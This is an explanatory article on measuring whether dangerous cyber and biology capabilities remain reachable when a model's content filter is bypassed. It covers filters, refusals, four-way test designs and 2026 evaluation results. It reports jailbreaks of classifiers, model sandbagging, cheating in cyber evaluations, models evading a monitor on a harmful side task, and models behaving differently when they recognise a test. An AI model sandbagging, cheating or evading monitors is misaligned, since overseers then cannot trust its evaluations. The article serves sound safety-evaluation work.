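# Does a dangerous capability stay reachable when a model's content filter is bypassed?

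## What does it mean for a capability to stay reachable when the filter fails?

A content filter is a system, separate from an AI model, that checks requests and blocks or reroutes the ones it classifies as dangerous. Companies that sell access to large language models use filters because the training that makes a model good at programming or biology can also make it useful to someone attacking a computer network or trying to grow a pathogen. Filters make mistakes, and some users try to get past them. Evaluators therefore ask what a user could still obtain if the filter stopped nothing (full bypass). A capability stays reachable under full bypass if the model has it and no remaining safeguard blocks it.

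In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), a request that triggers a classifier goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. A user who got past the classifiers would reach the model that Mythos customers have.

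### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in a web browser to take control of a computer. Together, two documents cover most of what happens next. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical deployment and a safety case for it, which is the argument a developer could make that the deployment is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards around a real model.

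An input filter reads only the request, before the model does any work. In Clymer and colleagues' design, it runs on every request, immediately rejects harmful ones and logs the incident. This rejection is called a filter block, and the model never receives the request. The filter has little information to judge by, since a security engineer and a burglar can ask the same question in the same words.

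If the request passes, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. The system prompt can only change how the model responds, not block a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Requests from a programmer who connects to the model directly may reach it without such instructions.

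The model itself has access to the whole conversation. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, can make it refuse the exploit request (a model refusal) or give general advice without the dangerous part. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. Refusal training leaves the underlying ability intact. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists among the method's limits that it modifies surface behaviour and that further training can undo it.

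If the model starts to comply, an exchange classifier checks the request and the answer together. This is easier than filtering the input alone, because a working exploit is recognisable even when the request was ambiguous. OpenAI's version for Astra has two tiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower monitor, which classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, further classifiers track the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check clears or blocks it.

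Account monitoring covers a user's whole history, so it can detect a pattern that no single conversation shows. Clymer and colleagues have the developer suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warn the user, then ban the account, with human review and a report to the authorities in the worst cases. Most of this happens after the user has received an answer, so it may well stop later requests but does little about the first.

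### What can be behind a failed filter

With the filter out of the way, the exploit request reaches the model, and one of three things is true.

When the filter fails, the model may still lack the capability. For example, it may write the requested program, but the program doesn't work. The model may also have the capability but refuse the request. If it has the capability and answers, whether the capability is reachable depends on later layers of safeguards. The filter is the sole barrier, meaning a safeguard whose failure alone makes the capability reachable, only if the model answers and no later layer acts.

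A raw test score doesn't distinguish refusal from inability, because both count as failing to give the right answer. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit, hands-on knowledge, the lack of which would hold back someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI treats the expert score of 80% as a warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined a large number of questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, so Astra may know enough to exceed the warning line.

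In another test in the same document, by contrast, refusals did not explain the low score. OpenAI asked Astra to predict how well three little-studied bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying receptors from different mammals. Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only model (a version that does not refuse) scored 0.45, both well below the preliminary warning line of 0.75. This is decent evidence that the capability is missing, though OpenAI cautions that all its capability tests give a lower bound, since better prompting or tools might reveal more capability.

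Reachability also depends on how the developer sets up the system for a particular user. On a set of tasks that call for proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, so the model clearly has the capability. These figures don't separate the effect of filters from that of the model's own refusals, so evaluators run filter-off tests, which disable the content filter and leave the other safeguards in place.

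### A formula for the chance of a useful answer

The path of a request can be written as a product:

chance of a useful answer = e × c × q × o

Here e is the chance that the request passes the filter, c the chance that the model then complies, q the chance that its answer is correct and useful, and o the chance that later layers let the answer through. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Full bypass sets e to 1, which reduces the product to c × q × o. If a provider runs both an input filter and an exchange classifier, an evaluator has to say which the bypass covers. An exchange classifier that is still running belongs in o.

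The table shows the exploit request with a filter that lets through 1 request in 20. For the model that refuses, c is 0.085 because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Behind the filter | e | c | q | o | Filter working | Full bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the capability | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.09% | 1.8% |
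| Model has it and refuses | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Model has it and answers | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 4% | 81% |
| Model answers, but an exchange classifier stops nine answers in ten | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 8.1% |

Fully bypassing the filter multiplies the figure in every row by 20, but the user gets a dependable source of exploits only when the model has the capability, answers the request, and has no further safeguard behind it. The refusing model and the model backed by an exchange classifier have nearly the same result, although a developer would have to work on quite different things to improve each one.

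The same scheme applies to the 60-question biology test, where Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra therefore complied on 44 of the 60 questions (c = 0.73) and answered 38 of those 44 correctly (q = 0.86). Multiplying c by q gives the raw score of 63%. An ordinary benchmark score for a model with its filters off is this product, so anyone who wants to measure capability alone has to separate the two factors.

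Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a measure close to this formula in *FUSE*, which tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. They define expected harm as (1 − non-compliance rate) × severity. Severity is a score out of 100 for how usable the hazardous content is when a model does comply, so it roughly corresponds to q. The non-compliance rate combines filter blocks and model refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no compliant answer to 18% of 200 open-ended questions, but only 1% were refusals in words. The other 17% came back empty, which Jin and colleagues attribute to filtering by the provider, though they inferred this from outside the system. If they are right, the filter accounted for nearly all of the non-compliance on those questions. Expected harm was 63.93 when blank responses were counted as safe. It was 77.18 on the assumption that the model would have answered those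 questions like the rest, close to the maximum of 77.96 for a model that never refuses.

They were dual-use technical questions, however, and the model answered most of them anyway. In a separate set of 298 conversations, an automated attacker pressed towards a harmful goal over five rounds. Opus 4.8 scored 98.5 out of 100 for holding its boundaries in the 57 conversations that contained no blank replies. So the same model can answer one sort of request and refuse another. But the apparent filtering left those 57 conversations alone, quite possibly because they were milder. Since the factors are conditional, a value of c measured behind a working filter may not hold once the filter is off and more blatant requests also reach the model. A related problem arises when an evaluator multiplies c from one set of requests by q from another.

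The formula also covers only one request, and attackers can make many. If a model complied with 8.5% of attempts and the attempts were independent, ten tries would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. OpenAI likewise accounts for repeated attempts in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, where a model passes only if it resists every attempt. For biology, however, the company worries less about a single answer getting through, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

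### Why assume that the filter fails completely?

The value of e depends on what attackers will think of next, which makes it hard to estimate, though an estimate would seem more informative than setting e to 1. Help Net Security reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's release had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that works across many prohibited requests. Three weeks later, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models had returned after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. A new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, which is a good result against a known method but doesn't provide a value of e for the next one. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning.

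Release also raises the odds of a bypass. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people can then look for weaknesses, and someone with no harmful aims may find a method and share it, which makes e jump for everybody at once. They simulated a sudden collapse of this kind. With their example parameters, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer who can respond within one month would have time to act. For a harm that takes only days to carry out, a one-month response would be far too slow. Their assumption is harsher than full bypass, because the simulated assistant behaves as it did before any safeguards existed. This puts c and o near 1 in the formula, along with e.

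A fair objection is that full bypass treats a filter that takes months to defeat the same as one that takes ten minutes, and a developer deciding on a release needs to know which it has. Clymer and colleagues devote most of their method to measuring that effort, by timing hired attackers, and they warn that overly cautious evaluations risk raising false alarms. But a full-bypass test measures something different from effort. If it finds that the model cannot do something, or refuses reliably without the filter's help, that finding still holds after the next jailbreak makes the effort estimate out of date.

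### Why ask about each capability separately?

All four factors change with the subject of the request, so there is no single answer to whether a model is dangerous without its filter. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. A blocked user may still get a useful answer from the fallback model, and how likely that is depends on which model it is.

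Anthropic also adjusts its filters one domain at a time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% that August to spare legitimate users, but kept virology and toxicology off limits. Within cybersecurity, the filters also differ by task. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so that capability has no filter to fail, while a filter still covers exploit writing in Fable 5.2.

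A model's willingness to help also varies by field. Jin and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4 at 97.0 for resisting pressure in biology and 82.0 in chemistry, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 67.2 in biology and 80.1 in chemistry. These scores include the effect of any provider filtering. Ability varies by field too. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, its top risk level, in cybersecurity and High, one level lower, in biology and chemistry.

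A correct answer also helps an attacker more in some fields than in others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, to which a model may add more. A cyberattack can run from start to finish online, so a model can supply most of the rungs. A biological attack still takes materials and laboratory work, and a chatbot can't supply physical materials, whether for a biological attack or, like enriched uranium, for a nuclear one.

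## How do you test a model with its filter out of the way?

An evaluator can switch off the filter and count the useful answers, but that count is hard to interpret by itself. They also need the count with the filter on, to see how much the filter was stopping, and the count from a helpful-only version of the model, which doesn't refuse, to see how much the model's own refusals were stopping. A full test therefore varies both the filter (on or off) and the model (deployed or helpful-only).

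### Two switches, four set-ups

| | Deployed model | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on | What an ordinary user gets | What a user gets if the model's refusals fail and the filter holds |
| Filter off | What a user gets if the filter fails and the refusals hold | What the model can do with neither safeguard |

Only the filter-off test, at the bottom left, directly measures what stays reachable under full bypass. The other tests help explain its result. Any later safeguard, such as account monitoring, has to stay the same across all the tests, or its effect gets mixed up with the filter's. A developer can offer both switches to outsiders. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators use helpful-only models and disabled classifiers to estimate how much protection a filter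 gives.

In this example with invented figures, an evaluator sends 200 requests for each of two dangerous capabilities, A and B, through all four set-ups and counts the useful answers.

| Set-up | Capability A | Capability B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on, deployed model | 2 | 15 |
| Filter off, deployed model | 20 | 150 |
| Filter on, helpful-only version | 16 | 16 |
| Filter off, helpful-only version | 160 | 160 |

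With neither safeguard, the model gives 160 useful answers for each capability, so it is equally good at both (q = 0.8 in the formula for a useful answer). The filter is also equally effective for both, cutting 160 useful answers to 16 (e = 0.1). The capabilities differ only in how much refusals reduce useful answers, from 160 to 20 for A (c = 0.125) and from 160 to 150 for B (c = 0.94).

If the filter fails, a user who asks for B gets nearly every useful answer the model can give, so the filter is the only barrier for B. A user who asks for A gets 20 useful answers, because the model's refusals still withhold the other 140. To get A reliably, a user has to defeat both the filter and the refusals.

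Still, at a rate of 20 in 200, a patient user would get some useful answers about A. If a single answer were enough to do the harm, an evaluator might reasonably call A reachable as well. The evaluator therefore has to choose a cut-off before the test, based on how many useful answers the harm would take.

The only safe way to find out how many useful answers the deployed model gives with the filter off is to run the test. The other three counts are enough to calculate that number only if the filter and the refusals act independently. For A, the invented filter and refusals do, so 2 × 160 ÷ 16 gives the right answer of 20. Suppose instead that both tend to stop the same blatant requests. The 16 requests that pass the filter and get useful answers from the helpful-only version would then be mild ones, and the deployed model might answer 8 of them. The same calculation would predict 80 useful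 answers with the filter off, even if the true number were still 20.

### Why published results often leave this out

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers' safety frameworks typically assess a model's capabilities first and its safeguards afterwards. If a developer runs the capability stage with all safeguards off and the safeguard stage with all of them on, A in the example gives 160 useful answers in the first stage and 2 in the second, while B gives 160 and 15. The safeguards seem to cut useful answers by 99% for A and 91% for B, but these figures don't show that B depends almost wholly on the filter.

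In early 2025, many companies didn't publish even that much. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, surveyed what leading developers had disclosed. OpenAI reported results for its o1 model both before and after safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, and Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often those versions still refused. DeepSeek's model card for V3 had no safety evaluation at all.

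Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model with and without its safeguards is useful because each test shows something the other misses. Testing without safeguards estimates the harm from a jailbreak or from stolen model weights, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Testing with them shows how the model behaves against the attacks testers thought to try, so it only gives a lower bound on the harm.

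A developer can also use the two results together to decide what to work on. A model that can't do anything dangerous but complies with every dangerous request may be safe to release, though its successor will need better safeguards. If a model is dangerous but refuses reliably, the developer might offer it through a restricted service and focus on protecting the weights. A model that is dangerous and compliant needs stronger safeguards before any release.

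Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models of the time, with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice set about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), sets illustrative limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions. When the researchers turned some of these into open-ended dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with less than 15%. They therefore recommended better safeguards for GPT-4o and better protection of the weights for o1, even though the two models had similar knowledge. However, the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they relied on multiple-choice questions mild enough that the deployed models almost never refused them. This is a rough substitute for testing the models with their safeguards removed.

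One objection is that a developer only needs to show that the model lacks the capability or that its safeguards are reliable, not both. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also guide planning for later models and for the worst case. The objection seems right for a model that can't do the harmful task, since there is no capability for a bypass to expose. It is much weaker when safety depends on safeguards, because those can fail after release.

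Even if every company adopted the proposal, a test with only the filter off could still be missing. Bowen and colleagues count refusals from both the model and a separate classifier, and their version without safeguards has neither. Their two results therefore cover the model with all safeguards on and with all of them off.

By June 2026 Anthropic was publishing something closer to the full design. In the joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it states whether it ran each evaluation with the extra classifiers (Fable 5) or without them (Mythos 5). Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5, which keeps its refusal training, but used a helpful-only version for its automated tests on known biological weapons, because a model with refusal training tends to score too low on those. Both choices are sensible, but they make the cyber and biology scores harder to compare, since the model in the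 cyber tests might refuse and the one in the biology tests shouldn't.

Some reports don't make clear which safeguards were turned off. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its US counterpart CAISI assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the agencies compared it with closed US models whose "system-level safeguards" were disabled. The closed models with the strongest cyber skills ran code of their choice on an average of 20 of 41 tasks involving a browser component, and Kimi K3 did so on none. "System-level" probably means that the filters were off but the models could still refuse. If so, 20 of 41 is a filter-off result, but if the refusals were removed too, it measures only capability.

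### What refusals hold back in open models

A user who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't go through a provider's filter. Only the bottom row of the four-way table applies to them, so open models show what refusals do alone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

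Their measure is accuracy × compliance, or q × c in the formula. A companion article, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), reports biology results for five Llama-3 models. Larger models were more accurate on WMDP's biology questions. The original models tended to refuse open-ended dangerous questions, while the altered versions mostly complied. The gap therefore widened as the models grew.

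Part of this result follows from how it is measured. Once the altered models answer nearly everything, their score is close to their accuracy, which rises with size. The finding still matters because the same refusal training holds back more in a more capable model, so more becomes reachable when that training fails. For a closed model, this suggests that a filter-off test on one generation is weak evidence about the next.

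The exact size of the gap is less certain. Accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions and compliance from a different, open-ended set, so multiplying the two assumes that a model knows as much about the questions it refuses as about the ones it answers. Dombrowski and colleagues describe their datasets as small, and they used only two ways of removing refusals. The models are also old now, so the trend of a widening gap is a better guide to current systems than any single figure.

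### What to count as success

An evaluator can count whether the model complied, whether its answer was correct, and whether the user could use it to complete the whole task. Compliance is the easiest to count but the least informative, since a model can comply and still give useless instructions. Correctness is harder to judge, and the test's format affects the score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right.

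Completion matters most for harms that take many steps. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task only 36% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. Refusals can also prevent completion. A model that helps with 19 steps and refuses the last has a compliance rate of 95% but a completion rate of zero, although an attacker might manage the last step without it. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic studies whether the model can help somebody through a long task with many bottlenecks, instead of scoring single answers.

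Some long tasks have an objective check, such as whether the model obtained a particular password. This avoids disputes about quality, but evaluators still need to look at how the model got the result. AISI, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some apparent successes may not demonstrate the skill being tested.

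Evaluators increasingly use another model to grade free-text answers, as Bowen and colleagues did for compliance. The grader's errors become important when success is rare. If it wrongly passes 1 answer in 50, a model with no capability will appear to succeed about 6 times in 300. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemistry and biology benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to state whether they compared an automated grader with human graders or other automated ones. If people do the grading, developers should report how often the graders agreed.

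### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose the deployed model, with its filter off, gives no useful answers in 300 attempts. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore only just rules out a rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and lower rates remain possible. With zero successes in n attempts, the upper limit on the rate at that confidence level is about 3/n, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

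At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.1%, it is still nearly 10%. Seeing no successes in 300 attempts is therefore reassuring about a harm that needs dozens of good answers in a row, but much less so about a harm that needs only one.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and when they aren't, it can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chances. A person who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula suggests. Someone who sends a hundred copies of one request may do worse, because all the copies may fail for the same reason. This is also why an evaluator learns less from 10 requests sent 30 times each than from 300 different ones.

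Small samples also make comparisons less reliable. Bowen and colleagues based their compliance rates on 39 questions, so a rate of 10–15% comes to roughly four to six answers. Five out of 39 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to over 25%, so the true rate could be above or below their illustrative 20% limit. In the example with capabilities A and B, 200 requests are plenty to distinguish 20 useful answers from 150, but not 16 from 20. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise or stable. In a four-way comparison, most of the attempts would then go to close results and rare successes.

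### What can distort the result

#### Refusals that look like inability

Refusals can lower a score substantially, as Astra's did in OpenAI's 60-question biology test. Testing a helpful-only version should prevent this, but only if that version has actually stopped refusing. According to Bowen and colleagues, Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 as running "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests. Evaluators should count refusals separately in every set-up, including those where none are expected. Charnock and colleagues add that access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit on its ability.

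#### Deliberate underperformance

A model might do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. It could recognise a test of dangerous capabilities and hide its ability so that it doesn't trigger new restrictions, or it might just make less effort on a task it treats as harmful. Either way, the set-up with no safeguards would understate what the model can do, and the remaining safeguards would look less important than they are.

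Anthropic checked for sandbagging before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sampled 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests: 1,700 from biology tests on the helpful-only version, and 500 from cyber tests and 240 from AI research tests on Mythos 5. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging, such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and gave a separate score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed every transcript that scored more than 1 for sandbagging or more than 3 for concern.

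There were only nine such cases. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but decided to make a proper attempt. In two, it planned in its reasoning not to try too hard to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In the last, a model declined to use a trick that would have unfairly improved its benchmark result.

Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging and that the helpful-only version's hesitation probably had little effect on the results. The helpful-only version generally did the work even when it expressed concern, and it tended to point out weaknesses in its output, so an expert working with it would probably notice if it held back. Some of the most important biology tests also used harmless tasks, which gave the model no reason to hesitate.

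Nine cases in 2,440 is low for such a strict threshold. But the check relies on another model finding signs in a transcript, so it would probably miss a model that underperformed without writing anything revealing. The result also shows that "helpful-only" is a matter of degree, since this version still reasoned about whether to help.

A model could also avoid detection by misbehaving too rarely to show up in a small test. Anthropic tested whether its models could do this by telling them to take a harmless action 1% of the time, with 4,000 samples in each condition. The models took the action at all only when they had a source of randomness or were prompted to create one. This suggests they didn't have good control over rare behaviour on their own, but the test didn't measure whether they would use such control to avoid detection.

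#### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 generally had a high level of awareness of being tested, both in its internal activations and in its answers when asked afterwards whether a conversation was real. Awareness was lowest in scenarios Anthropic built from real programming sessions. The measures agreed only weakly with one another, so it isn't clear exactly what each one is measuring.

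To see whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers dampened the activations associated with that awareness in 200 simulated scenarios. One of three interventions had a clear effect. The model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more, including by cooperating more with human misuse. It still rarely helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some unrelated control interventions changed behaviour by a similar amount, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the effect is real, a test with the filter off will make refusals look somewhat more dependable than they are in ordinary use.

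Awareness of being tested can also make a model more compliant. In one biology transcript, the helpful-only version justified its help partly by reasoning that it was in an evaluation. A deployed model that reasoned this way would comply more in the test than in real use, so the filter would seem more necessary than it is.

#### Too little effort by the evaluator

Elicitation is evaluators' term for the work of getting a model's best performance, which includes choosing the wording of the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. Weak elicitation makes every capability look smaller than it is. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the model's performance was still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that higher limits change which tasks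 agents can solve and how fast the leading models appear to be improving.

Prompts can affect results as much as budgets, so testing with only a standard prompt can make a model seem incapable of something it can do. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and measured a success rate near zero with its standard prompt and 9.2% with an optimised one.

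Uneven effort is also a problem in the four-way design. If experts spend weeks drawing out the helpful-only version's capabilities and an hour on the deployed model's, part of the difference in results will come from effort but look like the effect of refusals. Each set-up needs the same tools and budget, and testers should record any extra adaptation.

#### A helpful-only version that differs in other ways

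Changing a model so that it stops refusing may also make it better or worse at the task. In some cases the helpful-only version also comes from an earlier stage of training, as did the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic used for its expert tests and its automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic expected that version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but didn't compare them directly. It did compare the two models' behavior, in about 1,450 simulated investigations of each. Like the final model, the helpful-only version very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The two differed most in their apparent wellbeing and in how well their actions matched their stated views, because the helpful-only version would often say that it shouldn't help and then help anyway.

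An evaluator can directly compare the abilities of the helpful-only version and the deployed model on tasks that neither refuses. Bowen and colleagues propose, as part of the definition, that a version without safeguards should be at least about as capable as the deployed model on uncontroversial subjects. In their tests on Llama-3 models, helpful-only versions refused far less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. So the two versions can match closely, but a developer has to check each time. If the helpful-only version is weaker, the evaluator will underestimate how much capability the refusals were blocking.

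### What evaluators need from developers

Only the developer of a closed model can turn off its filter or supply a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. The four-way test needs only black-box access, as long as the developer provides each version. Deeper access would help with the distortions, for example by letting an evaluator check the activations for signs of test awareness.

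Developers have reason to be careful, because a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked report on a filter's weaknesses would help people defeat it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and tight limits on who sees what. Evaluators are also short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups, Apollo and AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is little time to run four versions of every test.

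The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. Neither specifies which safeguards should be off. SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks that helped to write AEF-1, asks more specifically for a version as close as possible to the one users will get, and for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. It then publishes which versions it had for each test and says so if its access was inadequate. For the four-way test, the developer would have to remove the filter and the safety fine-tuning separately as well as together.

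Reporting standards can at least make clear what a developer tested. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, calls for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. With those details, a reader could place each score in the four-way table. STREAM also calls for results under alternative conditions, which comes close to calling for the filter-off test. But it sets standards for the report, not the evaluation, so a developer can describe its tests fully without having run the filter-off test.

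### What the December 2026 cyber-range result can show

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its designers added strong security controls and did not deliberately leave a route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

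GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed on the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

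A perfect record, even over only 12 runs, is strong evidence of capability, because it makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely at the same 95% standard. The models also formed and tested their own ideas about how to proceed rather than following a known method. AISI regards the result as a lower bound, since better tools, a larger budget or a human assistant might improve it.

Some conditions made the task easier. Help Net Security reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, a Windows security feature was disabled, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's security design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major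 Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes the centre as cautioning that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

These conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks. How much it shows about reachability depends on which of the model's own safeguards were active, and AISI ran the test with the cyber safeguards disabled. The published accounts don't make clear whether that included both the refusal training and the filters. If both were off, the result is like the 160 useful answers in the example, where A and B look identical. Even if the refusals were still in place, the result would apply to a different version from the one users get. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released one has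 stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

To find out what a user could reach, AISI would have to repeat the test on the released model with only its filter off, and then with the filter back on. It would also have to leave account monitoring running, because OpenAI has far more time to notice a 15-hour attack than a single answer. At the median cost of a successful run, 12 runs in each of the three missing set-ups would come to about $6,000. Getting OpenAI to provide each version would be harder than paying for the runs.

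## Which deployed models depend on the filter for a dangerous capability?

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a filter-off test of a publicly available model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with the same refusal training, so a test of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off shows what a Fable user could get by fully bypassing the filters. The filter is the only barrier to writing exploits. In biology, whether it is the only barrier depends on the task, and for some other harms Fable's filters make little difference.

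### What Fable's cyber filter holds back

Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives cyber capability scores for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, because Fable's classifiers fired consistently in these tests and passed the work to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so this table uses the Opus scores to approximate Fable's performance with its filter working.

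| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 (standing in for Fable 5) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a full exploit of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least found a flaw that crashes the program | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it could at least write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
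| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

The Firefox test started from 50 kinds of crash in the browser. Each model had five attempts per kind to build a program that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but rarely ran its own code, while Mythos 5 usually ran its own code. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken in, so even a full score would not amount to taking over a properly protected browser.

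These differences matter because of how the fallback works. If a filter refuses dangerous requests outright, it withholds everything the model can do. If it passes them to a weaker model, it withholds only what the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't. With a fallback, and leaving out later safeguards, the formula for a useful answer becomes:

chance of a useful answer = e × m + (1 − e) × f

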